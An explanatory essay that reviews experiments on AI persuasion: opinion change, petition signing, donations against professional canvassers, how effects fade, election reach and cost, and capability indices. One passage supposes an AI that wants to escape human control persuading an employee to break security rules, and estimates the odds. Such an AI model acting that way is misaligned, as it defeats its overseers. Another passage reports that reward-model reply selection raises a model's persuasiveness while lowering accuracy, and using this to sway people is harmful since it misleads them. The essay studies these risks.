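*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

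Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed or said that it couldn't really hold an opinion. When a friend disagrees with us, we usually defend our view, partly to win the friend over, and defending it may help us keep it. There seems to be little point in defending it to a machine.

The time of day people exercise is a low-stakes topic, and someone who distrusts AI might well react differently when the topic is abortion or a favourite politician. But participants in the election experiments also knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still shifted their views. So telling people they are talking to an AI is probably a weak defence against persuasion, although it may be worth doing for other reasons.

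### From opinions to actions

People often agree with a cause and do nothing about it, so changing their opinion might not change their behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. An AI tried to persuade each person to sign one of them. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

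People who talked to the persuasive AI were more likely to sign than those who had a neutral chat, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other. In the experiment that measured donations, they also gave the organisation about 8 pence more on average.

However, the experiments found no clear relationship between how much a kind of conversation changed opinions and how many signatures it won. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other. Neither was distinguishable from zero, which means no relationship, while 1 would mean that the two effects rose together perfectly.

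Of the eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was the most effective at changing opinions but the least effective at getting signatures, with an increase of 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model mix all the techniques was the most effective at getting signatures, with an increase of 23.7 points. Getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act also worked well.

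One explanation is that the two effects came from different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not initially supported the petition, and the extra signatures came mostly from those who had. Information may persuade doubters without making them ready to sign, whereas supporters don't need more reasons but may need prompting.

The evidence that AI can both change attitudes and get people to act is stronger than the evidence that these two effects are unrelated. The correlation was based on only eight strategies, whose effects on signing differed by at most 7.5 percentage points, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the model that shifts attitudes most is also the best at getting people to act.

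The contest with human experts therefore needed a test of behaviour too. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to explain what a donation would concretely achieve, because this kind of information had worked well at getting people to act in the petition research.

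Compared with people who had a neutral chat, participants gave 17.2 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.4 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 13 pence. The difference of about 11 pence is more certain. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave also gave more.

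Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. But canvassers normally rely on talking, and typing gave them few ways to show warmth.

The stakes were also very low. The participants had only just received the pound, and nobody had to find a bank card or commit to a monthly payment. Getting someone to part with 17 pence of unexpected money is much easier than getting them to hand over their savings or vote against their party. The result makes it only somewhat more likely that AI could also beat professionals at these harder kinds of persuasion.

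### How long the effects last

In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants back for another survey. The debaters' audience had typically had their conversations ten months earlier, and the canvassers' audience about five months earlier. By then, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also shrunk substantially. Since so little of the AI's effect was left, its lead over the humans can't have remained large.

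About four and a half months later, participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus and again chose how much to give. The researchers could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation.

The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, which gave them more freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the data. But they reused the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments, and they had no obvious motive to produce a result that makes their main finding look less important. A bigger worry is that people who answer a survey invitation after ten months may differ from those who ignore it. But the decline is so steep that this difference seems unlikely to explain most of it. The decline also fits reasonably well with the fading that Chen and colleagues found after only five weeks.

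The fading of persuasive effects matters less when the persuader needs only one action. A petition signature or a donation still counts if the person later loses interest in the cause. The effect of a conversation on the day before an election would have little time to fade. A single conversation would probably do little to bring about slower changes, such as turning people against vaccines or democratic institutions.

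However, someone who uses a chatbot every day could hear the same argument many times. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or strengthen it. The quiz experiment gives some reason to expect the effect to weaken instead, at least when people catch the AI saying false things, but it covered only ten questions in one sitting.

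## From persuading one person to harming a society

A chatbot that beats champion debaters in an experiment could still have no effect on a country. Suppose a foreign government has such a chatbot and wants a party to lose a national election. Its plan works only if six things happen:

1. The chatbot reaches a large number of voters.
2. They pay attention for long enough to take in its arguments.
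3. Some of them change their minds.
4. They still hold the new view when they vote.
5. Enough votes change to alter the result.
6. No rival wins those voters back.

The experiments on persuasion mostly tested the third step. Researchers paid people to take part, which ensured that the first two steps happened, and nobody argued the other side. The follow-up surveys tested the fourth step and found that most of the effect had disappeared after some months.

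### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues tried to include the earlier steps. They use political scientist John Zaller's idea that voters have to receive a message before they can accept it. Most research on AI persuasion covers only acceptance, although campaigns spend a lot of money just to get voters to notice them.

Two experiments with 10,417 people in total measured acceptance. In the first, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the teacher's video about immigration raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment compared a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, the minimum wage and transgender people's use of public toilets. The chatbot did no better than the adverts, and it did slightly worse on one of the two measures.

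The researchers then estimated what each method would cost outside an experiment:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of those people who change their minds

The video had a lasting effect of about 5 percentage points on support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. But participants had to watch it, and the researchers had told them to pay careful attention. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain if the video were a YouTube advert that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the range was 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1%, which cuts the effect to 0.05 percentage points, or one viewer in 2,000. Campaign practitioners put the price of such adverts at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents per view, so persuading one voter costs $100.

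To recruit people to talk to the chatbot, they spent $199.74 on adverts on Meta's platforms, which produced 55 conversations. Running the model added about 5 cents per conversation. They also tried paying people a dollar to talk, and worked out the cost of recruiting through Prolific. They divided each cost by the same 5% effect, this time without any reduction.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Cost per persuaded voter |
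| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because the researchers assumed that the advert keeps 1% of its experimental effect and the chatbot keeps 100%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the chatbot, especially since people on Prolific engaged with it more willingly than people recruited through Meta. If the adverts kept 14%, as the median expert expected, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, it would cost roughly $340 to $530. Even if the chatbot kept 100%, adverts would match its lowest cost by keeping just over 2%. Nearly every uncertain assumption in the estimate favours the chatbot. The estimate also counts anyone who comes to support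 a tuition policy as a "persuaded voter", though many such people would vote exactly as before.

Chen and colleagues still judged the threat to be limited, mainly because people have to choose to talk to a chatbot. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and reaching all of them would persuade about 5,500 voters. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering a dollar, 73 wrote the chatbot at least two messages. Showing the advert to 130 million American adults would persuade an estimated 57,000 voters, and probably fewer if it didn't come from a university.

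By comparison, they estimate that a month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. That is 50 voters persuaded per 100,000 people who see a YouTube advert, compared with about 44 per 100,000 who see the Meta advert. On these figures, the chatbot isn't much harder to scale than the video. Neither persuades many people, which seems a better reason not to worry than the shortage of volunteers.

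Some of this is already out of date. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On immigration, four of these models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. The models argued the side they were given in all but one conversation, so refusals would hardly have hindered a campaign. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion as the immediate one, the chatbot's cost would fall by about a third, to between $32 and $49. However, the researchers didn't measure how long the new effects last or recalculate the costs.

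The newer models also required more effort from their audience. In the experiment with the video, a typical conversation lasted seven turns and the chatbot wrote about 600 words, while the video took at most a minute.

### Attention as the bottleneck

Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that chatbots can change minds and could make persuasion very cheap. But he calls persuasiveness the easy part. He argues that getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects such bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, for good purposes as well as bad ones.

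The Meta adverts support his point about attention, since fewer than 1 in 100 people who saw the offer of a dollar had much of a conversation. The election experiments fit his point about existing views, because chatbots changed people's support for candidates much less than other experiments changed opinions on policy. Attention may even become scarcer if every campaign can produce as many messages as it likes, because each voter will still have the same number of hours to read them.

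But attention may not be a fixed limit. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, also thinks AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab, but defines persuasion broadly enough to include capturing attention and building relationships. On that definition, capturing attention is partly a skill. The best human performers are extremely good at it, and a model might become good at it too. Experiments that pay people to listen wouldn't measure this skill, so a model's real influence could grow while its measured persuasiveness stayed the same.

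### An illustration with ten million voters

The next calculation combines assumptions with numbers from different studies, so it is not a forecast. It assumes that in a country of 10 million voters, 1% talk to a persuasive chatbot, and 4% of those change how they say they will vote. The 4% is an assumption, slightly below the lasting effect on policy support that Chen and colleagues used. The calculation also assumes that only 14% of the effect carries over outside the experiment, a figure taken from their median expert's guess about video adverts.

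| | 1% reached | 30% reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters who have a conversation | 100,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Voters who change their stated intention (4%) | 4,000 | 120,000 |
| Changes that survive outside an experiment (14%) | 560 | 16,800 |
| The same, using the experts' lowest and highest guesses | 40 to 2,400 | 1,200 to 72,000 |

A voter who switches from one leading candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. The 560 switches move the margin by 1,120 votes, which would matter only in an extremely close election. If 30% are reached, the margin moves by 33,600 votes, or about a third of a percentage point. That could decide a close election, but most elections have wider margins.

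Raising reach from 1% to 30% multiplies the result by 30. Raising the share of people the chatbot persuades from 4% to 100% would multiply it by only 25. A test of persuasive ability alone would therefore not measure reach, the factor with the most room to grow.

The 14% is the weakest number in the calculation. People who open a chatbot by choice may pay more attention than people waiting for a YouTube video to start, or they may be more stubborn than paid participants. The calculation also leaves out rival campaigns. If one persuades 12,000 people the other way, the net gain falls from 16,800 switches to 4,800. Rivals will usually have access to similar models, so some cancelling out seems likely, though less so if one side works in secret.

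### Ways around the bottleneck

People may no longer need to be lured to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbot services had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Before the November 2026 US midterms, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (The Standard, 2026) reported a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race. About two in five had already received election information through an AI search summary. So a reach of 30% isn't far-fetched. But only 1% considered AI their most credible source, and reading a summary is very different from spending ten minutes with a chatbot that is trying to change your vote.

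Most campaigns also don't control the answers popular chatbots give people, although they are trying to influence them. According to The Standard, the left-wing group Run for Something tracks model output about candidates and recommends ways to change it. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite.

Outsiders can sometimes succeed. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a probably AI-generated video with links to Russia falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video. She worries that a chatbot's answer gives such a story more credibility than any social media post could. The people behind the video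 didn't need a persuasive chatbot of their own, because other people's chatbots repeated their claims. No test of persuasive ability measures how readily a chatbot repeats falsehoods.

Companion chatbots raise a different concern, because their users already give them attention and often affection. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. The paper points out that these relationships have no natural end. Some users of the companion app Replika felt guilty about deleting or neglecting their chatbot, and one wrote of wanting to make sure the chatbot would be all right without them. Users this attached would presumably listen if their chatbot recommended a product or a politician. The paper also suggests that if companions become common, a larger share of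 the social influence on people would come from AI instead of from other people.

This is mostly theory so far. Knox and colleagues present their causal claims as hypotheses for others to test. Attachment to a chatbot doesn't prove that it can change someone's politics, since people can ignore the political opinions of close friends. Still, the experiments with strangers can't rule out a much larger effect from a chatbot that has been someone's companion for several years.

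Repetition could also make up for fading. Suppose someone talks to a persuasive chatbot every five weeks, each conversation adds the same effect, and the total fades between conversations as it did in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, to 57%. The effect just after each conversation then levels off at

total effect = effect of one conversation ÷ (1 − 0.57)

or about 2.3 times the effect of a single conversation. This is probably too generous, since the chatbot would run out of new arguments and the listener might get annoyed. But even on this assumption, frequent conversations produce a bigger and steadier effect and not unlimited control over what people believe.

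Persuasion can also do damage without changing anyone's mind. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from an online forum, suggests that AI could help ideologies keep their followers. People might then restrict themselves and their children to content that matches their beliefs, for fear that someone else's AI would manipulate them. In the extreme case, this would produce completely isolated groups or a stable authoritarian state. The scenario is speculative, but it reveals a gap in the experiments, which count someone who keeps her old opinion as unaffected even if a chatbot is the reason she kept it.

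The owner of a popular chatbot can skip the first two steps, because the chatbot already has users and the owner decides how to train and instruct the model. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK in which post-training for persuasion made more difference than the size of the model. An owner is better placed than almost anyone else to do such training. Chen and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that malicious actors who gained control of widely trusted AI systems could run mass campaigns quickly and aim them at particular groups.

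A blatant attempt would probably fail, because journalists and competitors can ask several chatbots the same question and compare the answers. A slight tilt on a few topics would be much harder to notice, and could arise without the owner wanting it. Prospect's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* reports a study that found more than ten times as many documents from Chinese state media as from Chinese Wikipedia in the text that developers use for training. Models including Claude and ChatGPT gave answers favourable to the Chinese government, especially to questions in Chinese. The study is evidence that a government can tilt the answers of a foreign company's model, but not that users then change their minds.

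Some harms need hardly any reach. An AI system that wanted to escape human control, or a spy using one, might need help from only one official or engineer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that an AI could convince people to act on its behalf before it was able to act in the world by itself. Suppose a model can approach 50 employees, and each has an independent 4% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is

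1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87%

If the chance is 0.5% each, the total is still about 22%. These numbers are invented, and the real chance that an engineer would break her employer's security rules may be far lower. One of the 50 might also report the first attempt, which would end the others. But the calculation shows why an average shift in opinion is the wrong measure for this pathway, which depends on whether the model can find and persuade the most susceptible person. Experiments that average over thousands of people aren't designed to measure that.

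### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

By late 2026, people had some chance to see whether AI persuasion was working outside experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write news stories. The operators invented seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Some legitimate outlets published them. Most of the articles were about US-Iran relations, not the elections, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

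The operators had solved the problem of getting attention with little effort, by convincing a few editors to publish their articles and so reaching those editors' readers. It is unclear whether the readers believed any of it. An audience that already trusts a newspaper is valuable, but someone who reads one article on foreign policy is exposed to much less persuasion than someone in a long conversation.

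Other operations seem to have failed at the first step. CNA reports that the research firm Graphika examined three groups of China-linked accounts on X before the midterms and found that they got most of their attention from within their own circles. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation, used more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts, boosted by over 1,000 automated accounts. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, gave CNA a view close to what Simon would predict, that most small operations never reach a real audience, though they can do more if an influencer or politician shares their material.

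Domestic campaigns, by contrast, could pay for attention. Spending on AI-generated political adverts rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million in 2026, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of this spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The Democratic candidate Abdul El-Sayed won after one advert showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and Talarico won after another showed him drawing in a Bible with a crayon.

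Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, gave KPBS a plausible explanation. He said the adverts were often absurd, whereas true stories told by real people tend to work better. A programmer in Dallas remembered thinking that the adverts he saw were clearly fake but couldn't remember anything else about them. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, expects AI adverts in 2028 to be as good as other adverts and impossible to tell apart from them.

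The election results are weak evidence about whether the adverts worked. The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted, and an advert can gain votes for a candidate who still loses. If the $187 million persuaded voters at the $100 each that Chen and colleagues estimated for ordinary adverts, it would have persuaded about 1.9 million people across many races, an effect that could easily go unnoticed in a landslide. Not all of this effect would be uplift from AI, since the campaigns could have spent the money on ordinary adverts instead. Most importantly, the adverts were short videos, so they tested whether AI can produce good propaganda cheaply and provide little information about what a persuasive chatbot can do in conversation.

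Tadepalli goes further than this evidence allows. He argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency had superhuman persuasion technology, we should see it working, and he concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. He is probably right about very large effects. If AI conversations had reached tens of millions of voters and shifted them as much as they shifted participants in the best experiments, pollsters would probably have noticed. Small effects could have gone unnoticed. Some operations may also still be secret, and the political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that targets have a reason to keep quiet. Bode and Groome (2026) write in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about how effective the technology is remain open even after the midterms.

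Election results also wouldn't show any damage to trust. Saifuddin Ahmed thinks the bigger threat is that people slowly lose confidence in institutions. Once convincing fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a real recording as fake. This harm doesn't depend on anyone believing the fakes. Many unconvincing ones could be enough, so the harm may have little to do with how persuasive any model is.

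Persuasive ability probably matters more directly for fraud, which needs fewer steps. A swindler only has to get someone's attention and hold it until they pay. Usually nobody argues the other side, and it makes no difference if the victim regrets it the next day. If a model doubles the share of targets who pay, the swindler's takings double, whereas extra switched votes change the result of an election only if it is close. A romance scam can take weeks of affectionate messages, so a human can run only a few at once, while a model can keep thousands of conversations going.

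The Google DeepMind experiment in which a chatbot talked people into investing in a fictitious fund is some evidence for this concern. But it compared the chatbot with printed cards, not with an experienced swindler, and the stakes were small. Total losses from fraud wouldn't show how much chatbots help criminals either, because criminals ran the same scams before they had chatbots.

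## General capability and what it predicts

Researchers can also measure how capable a system is across many tasks, rather than at persuasion alone, on the theory that a system that gets better at most things also gets better at harmful things. A general score might give some warning of dangers that researchers have not thought of and so cannot test for directly. But this works only if harmful abilities rise with general capability. Hacking ability and knowledge of biology seem to, while persuasion seems to rise much less.

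### Three meanings of intelligence

People often call general capability "intelligence", but they use the word for at least three things:

- Skill at abstract problems is the ability to work out something unfamiliar. The textbook chapter *Intelligence* cites a definition close to this by the AI researcher François Chollet: how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skills.
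- Breadth of competence is how many different tasks a system does well. According to the chapter, the chess program AlphaZero beats every human, but at only about 0.01% of cognitive tasks, while GPT-4 beat about half of skilled adults at perhaps 15% to 20% of them. These percentages are guesses, since nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks.
- Ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments" is the definition of the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter.

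A system can be strong on one kind of task and weak on another. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as those in ARC-AGI but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern.

The third meaning is the most relevant to harm, but it comes close to defining intelligence as power, the ability to get what you want in most situations. Money, allies and a good reputation all add to that ability, so on Legg and Hutter's wording a person becomes more intelligent by inheriting a fortune. A system that can achieve nearly any goal can achieve harmful ones, so it is true almost by definition that the most intelligent systems could do the most harm, but this doesn't help anyone identify those systems.

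One way to avoid this is to compare agents with the same resources. If two people start businesses with the same savings and contacts, and one keeps doing better, her ability is probably the reason. But intelligence measured this way no longer guarantees power, because resources are rarely equal. A brilliant prisoner may achieve less than a dull minister, and an AI system that can only type into a chat window is in some ways more like the prisoner.

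Benchmarks mostly measure abstract skill and breadth, so the claim that a high-scoring system could achieve its goals in the world needs separate evidence.

### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates how capable the models are and how hard the benchmarks are at the same time, because models are tested on different benchmarks. A simple average could rank an old model that scored 80% on easy benchmarks above a better new model that scored 40% on hard ones.

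*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical model behind the index. The predicted scores follow an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 73%, and one at 170 should score 95%.

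A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. This lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both of their tests.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts OpenAI's model of that name at 167. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Other models have improved by only 6 points a year.

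The index has no maximum, but it can keep separating the best models only if people keep writing harder tests, because each benchmark it uses has a maximum score. Chen and colleagues cite figures showing that the best score on GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, rose from 54% to 93% between June 2024 and December 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which contains research-level mathematics problems. On the invented benchmark above, models at 170 and 180 would score 95% and 98%, a gap that a few faulty questions could hide.

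Epoch AI acknowledges two other weaknesses in the index. Developers can train for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. A highly specialised model may also get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field, which is a serious problem for anyone using the index to spot dangerous models.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that a score may rank models correctly without measuring how far apart they are, so it can't show whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI says a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the score. Harm is probably one of them, since an extra 10 points might make no difference to an attack that still fails at one step, and the next 10 might make it work.

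### Task length and training compute

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in spring 2026. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it can no longer measure the strongest models reliably.

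When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point increase roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would correspond to 3.4 doublings, and Astra's horizon would be about 38 hours. METR's tasks are too short to check this.

A 50% success rate may be high enough to worry about when an attacker can retry freely, because five independent attempts would produce at least one success about 97% of the time. The same rate might be useless for a task on which a single failure raises the alarm.

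The third measure is training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. A common estimate is

compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can estimate this total, called compute, before training begins, so it can give earlier warning than any test. That is partly why some laws use compute as a threshold.

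Compute has no maximum value, but it has become a less reliable measure of capability. Companies often keep the figures secret, so outsiders have to guess. The formula also leaves out the computation a reasoning model does while answering. Two versions of a model with the same training compute can have very different abilities if the developer changes the post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves.

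### Whether one factor explains the scores

A single number summarizes a model's capability well only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Researchers check this by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If that sum captures nearly all of the variation, the individual scores add little information.

Several studies have found a strong common factor in models' test scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) analysed 591 models' scores on 12 tests, and its general factor explained around 66% of the variation, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that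 the first factor explained nearly 80% of the variation among 77 models not yet trained to follow instructions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

In Krakauer's own analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks, a single factor explains 90% of the variation in scores, compared with typically 40% to 60% in human intelligence testing. That doesn't mean models have a more unified intelligence than people. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet would also know more words, because the older children are ahead on both. Comparing models released years apart creates a similar correlation because, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out, they differ on almost any task.

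One way round this is to compare only models from the same period. When Krakauer did this with four benchmarks, the first factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later models. He takes this as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. They may be, but the last group contained only four models. Four models can differ along at most three independent factors, so the first factor must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random, and it usually explains much more.

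Among newer benchmarks, the common factor is weaker but still dominant. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the common factor accounted for about half of the variation in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. A second factor was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on this second factor were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The paper calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

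The post suggests two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, separate abilities improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. The two worlds produce similar benchmark scores. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding doesn't seem to have made its models exceptional at mathematics.

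This greatly affects how well general capability predicts harm. In a deep world, every more capable model is also better at hacking, persuasion and weapon design, whether or not anyone intended it. In a contingent world, a dangerous ability improves only if developers train for it or something close to it. They already train hard for coding, which is close to hacking, but they have less commercial reason to make a chatbot that can change people's minds about immigration.

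The four-axis post tries to replace the single score with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. Its model predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker had a score, so the researchers had to add assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. They also assumed that strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another, which isn't true of an attack that fails if any step fails. They tried a version in which a task needs all of its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge.

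Explaining scores that researchers already have is also easier than predicting new ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tests prediction by hiding one of 19 subtasks, estimating capability from the others, and then using the lowest 80% of results on the hidden subtask to predict the highest 20%. An early warning has to make the same kind of prediction, from today's models to stronger ones.

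### Whether bigger models are more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of how persuasion relates to model scale. Its three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, included 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average. The researchers told each model to persuade, using one of eight approaches chosen at random, and measured the attitude shift on a 100-point scale against a control group.

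The size comparison included 17 of the models. The largest, Grok-3, was trained with an estimated 64,000 times as much compute as the smallest. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with an extra 1.59 points of attitude shift, with a plausible range of 1.07 to 2.13.

Companies post-train their models in different and secret ways, which could distort this result. The researchers therefore gave a set of open models identical post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The gain for each tenfold increase was 1.83 points among these models, compared with 0.32 points among models that companies had post-trained themselves, where the true gain could easily have been zero. Size does seem to help, but other differences among commercial models can hide the effect.

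The clearest example is GPT-4o. OpenAI's March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the two were thought to be the same size. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger. The slope gives the amount of extra compute that should produce the same gain:

extra compute = 10^(gain ÷ 1.59)

For 3.50 points, this is 10^2.2, or about 160 times as much compute. Applied to the estimate for GPT-4o, that would be about 13 times what Grok-3 used. The same formula can put the study's other results on a common scale:

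| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's newer post-training | 3.50 | 160 times |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of one written message | 2.94 | 70 times |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open models) | 2.32 | 29 times |
| Telling the model to give information | 2.29 | 28 times |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.43 | 1.9 times |

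These figures are rough. GPT-4o's improvement equals the gain from 44 times as much compute at the highest plausible slope, and from about 1,900 times as much at the lowest. The formula also assumes that the trend continues well beyond the models in the study. Still, even the lower estimate suggests that a developer could raise persuasiveness with far less compute through post-training than by building a bigger model.

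The reward model in the table is a second model that predicts which reply will change someone's mind the most. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. The researchers report that this raised the effect of a small version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had used about 50 times as much compute. The small model is free to download, and many laptops can run models of its size. Training models to copy successful conversations made no clear difference.

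The reward model helped company-trained models much less, adding 0.63 points on average. Their replies may have been too similar for choosing among them to make much difference. The same method therefore may not add several points to the best commercial model.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its accuracy ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

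When the newer GPT-4o was told to give information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its claims were also about 13 percentage points less likely to be accurate than the older version's. The reward model reduced accuracy by about 2 points. Training on successful conversations raised it by about 5 points but didn't make models clearly more persuasive.

The false claims seem to have been a side effect of making so many claims. Telling a Llama model to make things up produced more false claims but didn't make the model more persuasive.

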